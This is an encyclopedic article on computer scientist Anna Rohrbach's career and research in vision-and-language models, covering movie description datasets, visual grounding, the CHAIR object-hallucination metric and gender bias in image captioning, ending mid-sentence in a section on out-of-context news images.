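# Anna Rohrbach: career and research from Saarbrücken to Berkeley and Darmstadt

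## Career, main collaborators and field of research

Anna Rohrbach is a computer scientist who works on models that connect images or video with language. Such models describe a photograph in a sentence, find the object in it that a phrase refers to, or answer a question about it. Much of Rohrbach's research concerns cases in which the text does not match the image, as when a fluent caption names an object that the photograph does not contain. Since September 2023 she has been professor of Multimodal Grounded Learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany and a member of hessian.AI, the artificial intelligence centre of the state of Hesse. A multimodal model uses more than one kind of data, such as images, text and sound, and it is grounded when its words correspond to something in those data.

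### Education and posts

Before moving into computer science, Rohrbach studied for a master's degree in applied mathematics at Odessa I. I. Mechnikov National University in Ukraine from 2008 to 2010, according to her page, *Anna Rohrbach*, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. She first worked at the institute as an intern of Marcus Rohrbach, who was a doctoral student there at the time. His page, *Marcus Rohrbach*, lists her among his former interns as Anna Senina. She began her doctoral study in 2012. Her name appears as Senina on the preprint of her earliest paper, *Coherent Multi-Sentence Video Description with Variable Level of Detail* by Senina, Rohrbach and colleagues, and as Anna Rohrbach on the 2014 conference version.

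She submitted her thesis, *Generation and Grounding of Natural Language Descriptions for Visual Data*, to Saarland University in March 2017 and defended it on 15 May. Antonio Krüger chaired the committee. The thesis joins computer vision and computational linguistics. Its three reviewers were Bernt Schiele, her supervisor, and Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, both from computer vision, and Vera Demberg, from computational linguistics. The title page gives the degree as Doctor of Engineering (Dr.-Ing.). *Outstanding!* (2018), the Max Planck Society's brochure on Otto Hahn Medal winners, including Rohrbach, gives it as Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences, but the title page is the better authority.

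In October 2017, Rohrbach took up a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, hosted by Darrell, who had examined her thesis five months earlier. In the brochure, she described her new work as continuing to combine vision and language, with the emphasis now on making models "more interpretable and fair in their predictions". She became a research scientist at Berkeley some time between June 2018, when the Max Planck Society still listed her as a postdoctoral fellow, and November 2022, when Ponomar (2022) used the new title in *Multimodal Grounded Learning with Vision and Language*. Bogdan Ponomar runs AI HOUSE, a Ukrainian community for AI education, and the article summarises a lecture that Rohrbach gave for its charity course "AI for Ukraine".

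TU Darmstadt announced the professorship in *Research for trustworthy AI* (21 February 2023), with a start date of 1 September. It also announced Marcus Rohrbach's appointment to a second chair, Multimodal Reliable Artificial Intelligence. The state of Hesse supports both chairs through its research programme LOEWE, and both belong to hessian.AI, in which 13 Hessian universities take part. Each professor has a research group, and together they lead TU Darmstadt's Multimodal AI Lab, founded in 2023. In September 2023, the German Association for Pattern Recognition gave Anna Rohrbach its award for young scientists. The entry *Anna Rohrbach* in a computer science bibliography lists at least 62 of her papers from 2014 to 2024.

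### The basic tasks

Four tasks recur throughout Rohrbach's career, and a single photograph is enough to explain most of them. Suppose it shows a boy in a red jumper standing at a kitchen table, with a knife in one hand and an orange in the other, and a dog asleep under the table.

A captioning system takes a photograph and produces a sentence, such as "A boy is cutting an orange at a kitchen table." A classical recognition system would return a set of labels for the same photograph (boy, knife, orange, table, dog). A caption has to describe how these things relate to one another and leave something out, here the dog. Another writer might well have kept the dog and dropped the table, so captions are awkward to score because there is no single right answer to compare them with.

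Video description takes a clip and produces one or more sentences. A photograph of a boy with an orange may not show whether he is about to cut it or peel it, but a few seconds of film can. Telling "peeling an orange" from "cutting an orange" is one of Rohrbach's examples of why cooking videos are hard, since the two activities look much alike and involve little movement except of the hands. With longer videos, a system also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and keep to the subject, because a text that jumps from one thing to another reads unnaturally. If it writes "The boy takes an orange from the bowl. He cuts it in half", the word "he" is right only if both shots show the same person. The length that readers want also varies, since a cook may need every step, while someone searching an archive may only need to know that a person made a cup of coffee. One application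 is audio description, the spoken account of what is seen in a film that studios record for blind and visually impaired people.

Visual grounding goes the other way, from words to image. The system takes a photograph and a phrase, such as "the dog under the table", and outputs a location, usually a rectangle around the dog called a bounding box. A common method is to propose many candidate boxes r₁, …, rₙ, compute a score s(p, rᵢ) for how well each fits the phrase p, and return the box with the highest score. Scoring is difficult because the phrase can be anything, whereas ordinary object detection works from a fixed list of classes. A phrase may involve both counting and direction, as in Rohrbach's example "a second boy right from the car".

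In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question and answers in words. For the same photograph, "What is under the table?" should give "a dog" and "What colour is the jumper?" should give "red", so the model must use the question to select the relevant parts of the image.

"Grounding" also has a wider sense that covers all four tasks, namely that everything a model describes should correspond to something in the picture. Ponomar reports an example from Rohrbach's lecture in which a system produces "A bird is sitting on a branch" for a picture without a branch, an error researchers call object hallucination. A model that has learned from many captions can produce this sentence because it is grammatical and quite likely true of most pictures of birds.

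Models can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a false sentence about a video because most of its words fit. Park, Shen and colleagues (2022), with Rohrbach as last author, tested for this in *Exposing the Limits of Video-Text Models through Contrast Sets*. They used a language model and a set of rules to change the verb or the person in true descriptions of video clips, while keeping the result plausible. The models then had to pick the true description from a set of choices. All of them did worse than before, and newer models based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, lost their lead over older ones. A model can therefore score well at finding the right video for a text by roughly matching the topic, so a high score is weak evidence that it can tell cutting from peeling.

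### Language as a source of advice

Rohrbach's doctorate dealt with describing and locating. In Berkeley, Rohrbach added a third interest, models that take instruction in words. In a simple example from the lecture, a model misidentifies a bird flying over water, perhaps as a duck, because the water influences its decision. Rohrbach wants people to be able to correct the model as they would a child, by telling it to look at the bird. One method from the lecture, GALS, uses a short text such as "photo of a bird" to map the relevant image regions, then uses the map to train an image classifier to rely less on the background.

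For the harder case of self-driving cars, Rohrbach and colleagues built a system that controlled a vehicle and put its behaviour into words, with a description (the car slows down) and a reason (it is about to turn left). They trained the controller and the text generator to draw on the same regions of the video, because otherwise the reason might be unrelated to the action. The explanations revealed that the system neither attended to pedestrians nor reacted to them. The next version first summarised its observations in words and then predicted an action from the summary, which allowed people to give it advice. In the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers compared a model without explanations, one with explanations and one that took advice. People placed the most trust in the one that took advice, though they could trust a car more without it driving more safely.

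K-LITE, another project in the lecture, added definitions from outside sources to the names of things, such as "thinly sliced raw fish or meat" for "sashimi". The definitions helped with narrow categories like this one, where models like CLIP are weak, but performance fell when the outside source covered few of the categories or supplied irrelevant words.

### Collaborators

Bernt Schiele, who directs the department of Computer Vision and Machine Learning at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, supervised Rohrbach from 2012 to 2017. Their first joint paper, *Coherent multi-sentence video description with variable level of detail* (Rohrbach, Rohrbach and colleagues), presented a system for describing long videos in several connected sentences. The system predicted a structured summary of each stretch of video, turned it into text, and kept the sentences coherent by fixing one topic for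 the whole video. Human judges found the results more readable, correct and relevant than those of earlier work. In 2018, after her doctorate, Rohrbach and Schiele published a dataset on the typical locations of actions with Demberg and Nelson Mukuze, the first author.

After Marcus Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell was Anna Rohrbach's longest-standing collaborator. He was a co-author by 2016, a reviewer in 2017 and then the senior colleague throughout the Berkeley period. Their later work together includes Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues' *ReCLIP* (2022), which returned to visual grounding with a new generation of models. It aimed to locate what a phrase describes in an image without training on any example of the task. The method isolates each candidate object by cropping the image or blurring the rest of it, then uses CLIP to score how well the result fits the phrase. A controlled experiment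 on artificial images showed that CLIP by itself was largely incapable of spatial reasoning, so it would have failed on a phrase like "the cup left of the plate". Even so, the method narrowed the gap between earlier untrained methods and trained ones by up to 29 per cent on a standard test set. On images from a video game, it achieved a relative improvement of 8 per cent over models trained on real photographs. This advantage would probably shrink where labelled examples of the right kind exist.

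Lisa Anne Hendricks was one of Darrell's doctoral students when Rohrbach arrived. She finished her doctorate in May 2019, according to her curriculum vitae, and joined DeepMind as a research scientist. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), which lists Rohrbach and Hendricks as its first two authors, introduced CHAIR, a measure of how often captions name objects absent from the image.

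Kate Saenko of Boston University is the last author of that study. She was previously a postdoctoral researcher at the International Computer Science Institute and a visiting scholar at Berkeley, according to her Boston University *Profile*. A year later she and Rohrbach worked together on Hu, Fried and colleagues' *Are You Looking?* (2019), about programs that follow directions such as "turn right and stop at the door" through a building they know only from images. The researchers removed the visual input from two leading models, leaving them only the structure of the route. In buildings that had not appeared in training, these models did better than the originals. This is partly because a program can follow "turn right" using only the geometry of the route, although it needs an image of the door to follow "stop at the door". The researchers therefore trained separate models on different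 kinds of input, including a list of detected objects, and combined their predictions, which improved on the earlier results.

Marcus Rohrbach has studied or worked in the same three cities as Anna Rohrbach. He studied at TU Darmstadt, completed his doctorate under Schiele in 2014 and then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher with Darrell. In 2017, when Anna Rohrbach came to Berkeley, he moved to the AI research laboratory of Facebook, now Meta, where he stayed until his appointment in Darmstadt in 2023. During his Berkeley years, he and Darrell worked with Fukui, Park, Anna Rohrbach, who was still a doctoral student in Saarbrücken, and others on *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016), a paper on how to combine the numerical representation of an image with that of a text.

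In her thesis, Rohrbach specifies who did what in the joint work behind each chapter. She was the lead author of the papers behind four of the six research chapters: those on describing cooking videos, describing films, locating phrases in images, and describing videos while locating the people in them. Marcus Rohrbach led the papers behind the chapter on recognising cooking activities, and she contributed the method that focuses on the hands. The chapter on combining image and text is based on the 2016 paper, to which she and three Berkeley colleagues, Akira Fukui, Dong Huk Park and Daylen Yang, contributed equally. Those three ran the experiments on question answering, and she ran the ones on grounding.

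## Doctoral work: describing films and locating phrases in images

Rohrbach's first research used videos of people cooking. Marcus Rohrbach had set up a kitchen with several cameras at the institute, where he filmed volunteers peeling oranges or boiling spaghetti, as Schröder (2016) reports in *Der digitale Bildreporter*, an article in the Max Planck Society's research magazine. Anna Rohrbach and her colleagues took 185 cooking videos and asked online workers to describe each one in up to 15 sentences, then in three to five, and then in one. The resulting dataset, TACoS Multi-Level, has about 20 such sets of descriptions per video. The single-sentence descriptions hardly mentioned knives and bowls, and often used general verbs such as "prepare" and "cook" instead of "cut" and "take". A program therefore has to recognise the dish to produce a good one-sentence summary, and cannot simply pick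 a sentence from the long description. Rohrbach led this work and the later work on films, and computational linguists at Saarland University helped with the text analysis and the sentence generator.

The kitchen was too narrow a setting because the method relied on people labelling every step of each video by hand, with the activity, the tool, the object, and where the object came from and went. A list of 78 activities and 138 objects was enough for one kitchen, but no such list would cover the world outside it. Marcus Rohrbach also told Schröder that the route from video through labels to sentence was too long. The two researchers therefore set out to describe scenes from any setting and to get from recognition to sentence in one step.

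### Building MPII-MD

Feature films supplied the variety, and some already came with professional audio description. Producing audio description for a two-hour film can take up to 60 hours, so only a small share of films had it. Rohrbach, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) combined these descriptions with film scripts to build the MPII Movie Description dataset (MPII-MD), presented in *A Dataset for Movie Description*.

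Audio description exists only as sound, mixed into the film's soundtrack. The team bought 55 films on Blu-ray and compared each film's ordinary soundtrack with the version that includes the narrator. They assumed the narrator was speaking wherever the two differed by more than a threshold, which they had to adjust for each film. A transcription service then typed out these passages and noted their times.

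The team also collected 50 scripts from the web. Scripts have no timestamps, so a program matched the dialogue to the film's subtitles to place the descriptions that fell between lines of dialogue. The team kept a description only if at least half of the words in the nearby dialogue matched. Eleven films had both a script and an audio description, which makes 94 films in all.

Even the audio descriptions were not always in time with the picture, because a narrator has to wait for a pause in the dialogue and may speak slightly before or after the action. The team aligned every sentence with the picture by hand. They also removed sentences about the credits, on-screen text, sounds, or anything the film does not show, which cut about 19 per cent of the words from the scripts but less than 4 per cent from the audio descriptions. The finished dataset has almost 78 hours of video in 68,337 clips,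 which average about four seconds each.

Other researchers had already used scripts to train systems that recognise actions. But writers finish scripts before filming, and directors and actors then make changes. For example, in the script of *This Is 40*, a woman brushes her teeth to hide the smell of a cigarette, while in the audio description she puts chewing gum in her mouth.

Rohrbach used the 11 films that had both a script and an audio description to test which source describes the picture better. She selected 277 pairs of sentences covering nearly the same stretch of film and had five people judge each pair against the video, with no ties allowed. The majority found the audio description more correct in 66.1 per cent of cases and more relevant in 66.6 per cent. At least four of the five judges found the audio description more correct in 35.7 per cent of cases and the script more correct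 in 11.2 per cent. For relevance, the figures were 44.9 and 16.8 per cent. The worst script sentences had already been removed, so the gap between the raw sources is probably wider.

### Visual-Labels

MPII-MD pairs clips with sentences but does not mark which words refer to something visible. In *The Long-Short Story of Movie Description*, Rohrbach, Rohrbach and Schiele (2015) introduced a method called Visual-Labels to address this.

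The method starts with a program that analyses the sentences and picks out possible labels, which are single words or short phrases such as "look up". The researchers kept the 1,263 labels that occurred at least 30 times, sorted them into verbs, objects and places, and discarded those that fitted none of these groups, leaving 913 labels.

For each label, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that scores how well the label fits a clip. The verb classifiers used the movement of points from frame to frame, the object classifiers used the output of an object detector, and the place classifiers used a network trained to recognise scenes. They trained each group separately so that a clip labelled with the object "bed" could not serve as a counterexample for the place "bedroom".

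Many of the classifiers were unreliable, often because the word did not describe anything visible. The researchers measured reliability with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random clip with the label higher than a random clip without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They kept the 263 classifiers that reached at least 0.7.

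A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes sequences, then writes the sentence word by word. At each step, it receives the 263 scores and the previous word and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the scores for "enter" and "room" are high and the sentence so far is "Someone enters the", the next word is likely to be "room". The network uses "someone" because the researchers had replaced characters' names with that word in the training data.

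Treating the groups of labels separately helped more than removing weak classifiers. On METEOR, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a generated sentence matches a human one, the system scored 7.24 with all labels treated alike, 7.48 with three separate groups and 7.54 after the researchers also removed the weak classifiers. On the test clips it scored 7.03, against 6.27 for S2VT, a rival method in which an LSTM processes the video frame by frame. Human judges also ranked Visual-Labels first for correctness and relevance, but preferred the grammar of S2VT, which produced shorter sentences.

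All these scores are low, but even a program given the human description of each test clip and set to pick the closest match among the training sentences would score only 19.43. The system used 605 different words, far more than S2VT's 86 but far fewer than the 6,422 in the human descriptions of the same clips. Of the 100 sentences on which it did best, 44 contained the verb "look".

Schröder gives an example from a film scene in which someone leads a blonde woman in a white dress onto a dance floor and starts to spin her around. Rohrbach's system produced, in translation, "Someone is wearing a white dress, smiles and has white hair." The other two systems in the comparison both produced "Someone looks at someone", and one of them repeated it. Only Rohrbach's system mentioned anything particular to the scene. But it got the hair colour wrong and left out the second person, the dance floor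 and the dancing, so a blind viewer would have learned something about the woman's appearance but not what was happening.

Rohrbach told Schröder that the system kept making grammatical mistakes and sometimes failed to recognise complex scenes. When a teenager in sports clothes ran up a grandstand and away, it wrote only that someone was running in the street. In other cases, it missed that a person was running from the police. She said it was difficult to teach a computer such connections, and she wanted to work on them next, along with the actors' emotions. She would not commit to a date when the technology would be ready for the market.

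### The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge

Atousa Torabi and colleagues had meanwhile built a similar dataset, the Montreal Video Annotation Dataset (M-VAD), from the audio descriptions of 92 films on DVD. They separated the narration from the soundtrack automatically, with a technique also used in karaoke machines. The two teams combined their data for the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC), which they held at computer vision conferences in 2015 and 2016. Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Movie Description*.

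The joint dataset covers 200 films and about 150 hours of video. It grew from about 118,000 clips in 2015 to about 128,000 in 2016, after the organisers aligned more of M-VAD by hand and split many longer descriptions. For the final test, they added 20 films with 9,578 clips and released the video without the descriptions, so entrants could not adjust their systems to match them.

Human judges chose the winner because automatic measures were too easy to score well on. One entry in 2016 gave the same sentence, "Someone is in the front of the room", for every clip and received the highest METEOR score of either year, but judges rated it at least as helpful as the human description in only 1.6 per cent of cases. METEOR compares a sentence with a reference, and each clip had only one, so a bland sentence with many common words could score well. Across the 2016 comparison, METEOR scores fell as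 human ratings rose. CIDEr, which gives more weight to rare words, agreed best with the judges, with a correlation of 0.61.

There were four entries in 2015, including the organisers' own, Visual-Labels. Visual-Labels came first on most automatic measures, but the judges preferred the entry by Shetty and Laaksonen for correctness, relevance and grammar, and it won. The judges ranked Visual-Labels first among the entries only for how useful its sentences would be to a blind person. Its average rank was 3.26, against 3.29 for the winner and 1.57 for the human description. The judges were online workers imagining what a blind person would need, so their rankings are weaker evidence than the opinions of blind viewers would be.

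Six new entries in 2016 made ranking impractical, so judges instead decided whether each generated sentence or the human one was more helpful to a blind person. The winner, Temporal Tessellation by Kaufman and colleagues, was at least as good as the human description in 22.4 per cent of cases, ahead of Visual-Labels with 18.8 per cent. It beat every system that composed its own text by copying the most suitable sentence from the training data. Copying guaranteed good grammar and rich detail but produced nonsense when the match was wrong.

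### Later use and automatic audio description today

By 2017, almost 200 research groups had requested MPII-MD. Besides description, the 2016 challenge included tasks such as finding the right clip for a sentence and filling in a missing word. Researchers also used the data to train systems that answer questions about films.

In *REFRAMED*, Sterner, Lapata and colleagues (2026) call LSMDC the first large dataset to contain audio description, and trace some of its flaws into later work. MAD, a larger dataset from 2022, reused LSMDC's test material, and in 2023 other researchers turned part of that material into a benchmark for generating audio description. The Saarbrücken team had moved each sentence to the moment of the action it described, which makes sense for teaching a system what words look like on screen. However, a describer has to choose what to mention and find a pause for it, and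 a benchmark with these times reveals both choices to the system being tested. The missing names are also a problem, since listeners need to know who is doing what.

Sterner and colleagues therefore left both decisions to the system. They had a language model answer multiple-choice questions about ten films, using only the audio description. It answered 69.6 per cent correctly with a professional's description and 43.9 per cent with the best AI-generated one, which helped little, since the model reached 41.4 per cent with no description at all. When the relevant passage also had to come within ten seconds of the right moment, the scores were 61.2 per cent with the professional description and 17.3 per cent with the AI-generated one. The professional result comes from a single film. The two general-purpose models tested, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are also fairly small, so the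 strongest models of 2026 might do better.

A month later, in *What, When, and How*, Sterner, Lapata and colleagues (2026) improved on these results by using an optimisation program instead of the language model to set the timing. The model describes the scene, rates how much each event matters to the story and writes shorter versions of each description. The program then chooses the events, versions and starting times that maximise Σ σᵢLᵢ, where σᵢ is the importance of event i and Lᵢ the time spent describing it. Every description must fit into a gap in the dialogue, stay close to its event and finish before the next one starts. In the paper's example, the descriptions of four events don't all fit into a gap of 9.5 seconds, so the program leaves out a woman taking off her helmet and shortens another description. This worked better than having a language model make the same choices from the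 same information, but the system still fell significantly short of professionals.

In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026), professional describers reached a similar conclusion after rating descriptions of five films without knowing which ones people had written. In German, human descriptions averaged 0.1 errors each and 4.1 out of five stars, while GPT-4o's averaged 1.1 errors and 2.4 stars. In Italian, the averages were 0.4 and 2.6 errors. People mostly made mistakes of grammar or style, whereas the AI systems confused characters and invented events, which a blind listener cannot check. Each language had only one rater, and newer models have replaced those in the study. Still, the evidence from 2026 suggests that automatic audio description needs a human editor.

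### Locating phrases in images

The other half of the doctorate dealt with visual grounding. Training a system to find "a small boy" in a photograph normally requires many photographs in which someone has drawn a box around the thing each phrase refers to. These boxes are expensive, but captioned photographs are plentiful, so Rohrbach and her co-authors developed GroundeR (2016) to learn from phrases and photographs alone. It is based on the idea that someone who sees only the correct part of the picture should be able to reconstruct the phrase.

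GroundeR first generates about 100 candidate boxes in the photograph. One LSTM turns the phrase into a list of numbers, and an image network turns each box i into a list vᵢ. From these, GroundeR calculates a weight αᵢ for each box, with the weights adding up to 1. It then computes the weighted sum v = Σ αᵢvᵢ, in which boxes with a high weight dominate. A second LSTM receives only v and has to reproduce the phrase. If the phrase is "a small boy" but most of the weight is on a box showing a dog, the second LSTM is unlikely to reproduce it, and training adjusts the weights to make the phrase more probable. After training, the second LSTM is no longer needed, and GroundeR returns the box with the highest weight.

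When some hand-drawn boxes are available, training can also penalise a wrong choice directly. The total error becomes L = λL_att + L_rec, where L_att measures how far the weights are from the correct box, L_rec measures how badly the phrase was reproduced, and λ balances the two.

Rohrbach tested this on Flickr30k Entities, a collection of photographs with phrases and hand-drawn boxes, and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the phrase's box. Without any boxes for the phrases, GroundeR was right in 28.9 per cent of cases, although its image network had been trained on boxes from another dataset. With an image network trained without any boxes, the figure was 24.7 per cent. Using 3.12 per cent of the available boxes raised the result from 28.9 to 42.3 per cent, which was most of the improvement gained by using all of them. With all the boxes, GroundeR reached 48.4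 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best earlier method.

The results also show a weakness in reconstruction, since GroundeR can reproduce a phrase without locating it correctly. Trained without annotated boxes, it found 44.3 per cent of people but only 9 per cent of clothing and 1 per cent of body parts. A box around a whole person also contains the person's shirt, so the second LSTM can produce "a pink shirt" from a box that is far too large.

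Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling, the method from the 2016 paper with the Berkeley colleagues, improved GroundeR and won that year's visual question answering challenge for real images. It approximates the products of every number in the image's representation with every number in the text's, because calculating them all would take too much computing power.

Rohrbach's last doctoral project combined film description with grounding. In *Generating Descriptions with Grounded and Co-Referenced People*, Rohrbach, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) built a system that describes a clip, locates the people it mentions and determines whether they also appeared in the previous clip. It can then write "he" instead of introducing the same man twice as "someone". To train the system without labelling every face by hand, the researchers used GroundeR to match names in the film descriptions to heads on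 screen.

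## Research at UC Berkeley: invented objects, gender bias and misused news images

In June 2018, at its annual meeting in Heidelberg, the Max Planck Society presented Rohrbach with the 2017 Otto Hahn Medal for her doctoral work on video description and visual grounding. Up to 30 young researchers receive the medal each year. In the society's brochure, she asked how to build "interpretable and unbiased models" that can describe what they see, understand questions and explain their answers. She said one important application was making visual content accessible to visually impaired people, and that she was also excited about tasks in which machines have to act.

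### Object hallucination and CHAIR

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined captioning systems that scored well on standard measures but named objects that were not in the image. Rohrbach and Hendricks contributed equally, and Kaylee Burns was the third author. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of the standard measures, while another system's caption, which mentioned only the woman and the phone, scored 0.54.

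The team therefore developed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two ratios:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

Suppose three systems describe the photograph of the boy with the orange and the dog under the kitchen table:

- "A boy is cutting an orange at a table." This names three objects, all of them present.
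- "A boy with a knife is standing next to a refrigerator." This names three objects and invents the refrigerator.
- "A dog is lying under a table beside a chair and a bowl." This names four objects and invents the chair and the bowl.

Three of the ten objects are invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 3/10, or 30 per cent. Two of the three sentences contain an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Lower scores are better on both measures.

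To calculate the ratios automatically, the researchers used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined objects of 80 kinds and written five captions per image. A program searches each generated caption for these 80 kinds, using a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example, and a rule that a hot dog is not a dog. It counts an object as present in the photograph if people outlined it or mentioned it in a caption. With either source alone, the program wrongly flagged some objects as invented. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

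All the systems in the study used an LSTM to write the captions. Depending on the system, between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions for the standard test images contained an invented object. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rate. Rates mostly rose when the test images combined objects that had not appeared together in training. For TopDown, a strong system, the rate rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent.

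The training method also affected how often systems invented objects. One popular method at the time rewarded a system directly for high CIDEr scores. It raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. Another method trained a different system to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. It lowered the CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3 and the share of captions with an invented object from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent. In both cases, a developer choosing by CIDEr alone would have picked the version that invented objects more often.

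For individual captions, three standard scores had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.32 with the absence of invented objects. The researchers also had online workers rate captions from five systems for 500 images. CIDEr's correlation with these ratings was 0.282, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.322, so the combined score is still a weak guide to what people prefer.

To find out where the invented objects came from, the researchers trained two more models: an image model that predicted objects from the image alone, and a language model that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. They scored an invented word as 1/R, where R is its rank among the language model's predictions, so a word ranked first scores 1. In one example, a system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table,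 whereas "fork" was the language model's top prediction for the last word.

The researchers then removed parts of TopDown step by step. The more objects a version invented, the more its mistakes tended to resemble the language model's rather than the image model's. During training, one system's errors first resembled those of the language model and later those of the image model, so it apparently learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture. The invented objects also fit this explanation. The most common was a dining table, often after the word "sitting", and others included laptops next to cats and surfboards on beaches. This evidence is correlational but consistent. One invented object could also lead to another. When the researchers blocked invented words, the rest of the sentence changed in 47.3 per cent of cases.

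CHAIR depends on its list of objects, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes. "A bird is sitting on a branch" would pass even if the picture had no branch, because branches are not among the 80 kinds. CHAIR also ignores wrong colours, actions and positions. It does not penalise omissions either, so a system that wrote only "A dog" for the kitchen photograph would get a perfect result. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

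Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. A caption that mentions "a bench for people to sit on" does not claim that people are in the picture, but CHAIR counts them as invented if there are none. The same can happen with the ship in "a painting of a ship", the cars in "no cars are visible" and the remote control in "possibly a remote control". The researchers collected such mentions from the captions of five vision-language models and found that CHAIR counted 46 to 54 per cent of them as hallucinations.

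This hardly mattered for LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five models, which invented 28.2 per cent of the objects it described as present. Only about 2 per cent of the mentions CHAIR counted against it made no claim that the object was there. The four newer models invented only 5.7 to 8.9 per cent and used cautious or indirect wording more often, so such mentions made up 28 to 37 per cent of CHAIR's count. A developer could therefore improve a model's result by training it to hedge less, without making it more accurate. How serious this is depends partly on whether "possibly a bird" counts as a claim. Hsu and colleagues say it doesn't, though a blind user who hears it may well imagine a bird. Their objection to counting negations and paintings doesn't depend on that choice.

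Researchers still use CHAIR widely, but on much longer texts. The 2018 captions averaged about nine words. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies the measure to 500 random COCO images and allows descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same maximum and asks the models to describe each image in detail. Length has a large effect on CHAIRₛ. If each object named had an independent 5 per cent chance of being invented, about 10 per cent of captions naming two objects would contain an invented one (1 − 0.95²), as would about 40 per cent of captions naming ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Results are therefore comparable only when the prompt is the same and the descriptions are similar in length. Rohrbach's present group also uses CHAIR to compare ways of reducing hallucination, most recently in *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani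 and colleagues, 2026).

CHAIR measures how often errors occur but not why, so the 2018 study had to use separate models to look for causes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *DO-Bench* to test for causes, using yes/no questions about 124 artificial scenes. In some questions, they enlarged the object to make it easier to recognise. In others, they left the image unchanged and put a misleading statement before the question, such as a claim to be certain that the object is absent. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 did better than the smaller one at recognising enlarged objects (78.3 against 67.9 out of 100) but worse at resisting misleading text (14.0 against 21.8). Better vision alone may therefore not eliminate hallucinations.

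### Gender guessed from context

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied how captioning systems choose between "man" and "woman". A system that adds a table to a caption because someone is sitting may also write "man" because the image shows a snowboard. Burns and Hendricks contributed equally, and the preprint lists Burns first while the conference version lists Hendricks first. Rohrbach is last in both.

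The study used COCO images, which included about three images of men for every one of a woman. Systems trained on such data can exaggerate its patterns. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40 per cent of those written by people used a male word, compared with 81 per cent of the generated ones. The human captions also contributed to the problem, since people sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not visible.

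The team's system, Equalizer, adds two terms to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The Appearance Confusion Loss uses a copy of the image, I′, in which a patch of average colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss is the difference between the two probabilities:

|p(woman | I′) − p(man | I′)|

Hiding the person leaves only the surroundings, so training discourages the system from using a kitchen or a snowboard as evidence of gender.

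This term alone could produce a system that is always unsure. The Confident Loss therefore uses the original image and, if it shows a woman, penalises the ratio p(man) / p(woman). Suppose the system gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a small penalty. The probability of "person" is not part of the ratio, so the system can still choose a neutral word when it is uncertain. The full loss adds both terms to the ordinary captioning loss, with ten times the weight on the Appearance Confusion Loss.

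Equalizer reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.8 to 7.0 per cent, and from 19.3 to 8.1 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Training the ordinary system on as many women as men reduced the share on the same test set only to 18.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the imbalance remained within particular kinds of image, such as those with umbrellas, and that correcting it for every object would be impractical.

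The ordinary system used a female word for only 46.3 per cent of women and a male word for 34.1 per cent. Equalizer used a female word for 57.4 per cent and a male word for 13.0 per cent. For men, the share of correct words fell from 75.1 to 59.0 per cent because Equalizer wrote neutral words like "person" much more often. Some of the improvement for women therefore came from avoiding gendered words, but that does not explain why Equalizer also identified more women correctly.

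The researchers also checked whether the system relied on the right part of the image. They blanked out one small area at a time to find the one that most affected the gender word. For men, this area lay on the person in 51.1 per cent of cases, up from 40.4 per cent. Context still influenced the captions. When the person was hidden, Equalizer used male words about twice as often as female ones, and 65 per cent of its captions with a person and a motorcycle used a male word. The correct answers in all these tests came from other people's captions, since nobody had asked the people in the photographs about their gender. The researchers emphasise that the study therefore deals only with outward appearance.

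### Real photographs with the wrong captions

A genuine photograph and a genuine caption can mislead when someone puts them together. Such out-of-context images are a common form of misinformation because they take no skill to produce. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) investigated whether a program could find convincing pairings automatically. Grace Luo was the first author and Rohrbach the last.

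The team started with photographs and captions from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. Random pairs would have been too easy to detect, since CLIP could pick the right photograph out of five for 97.4 per cent of captions. The researchers therefore used four ways of finding a plausible wrong photograph:

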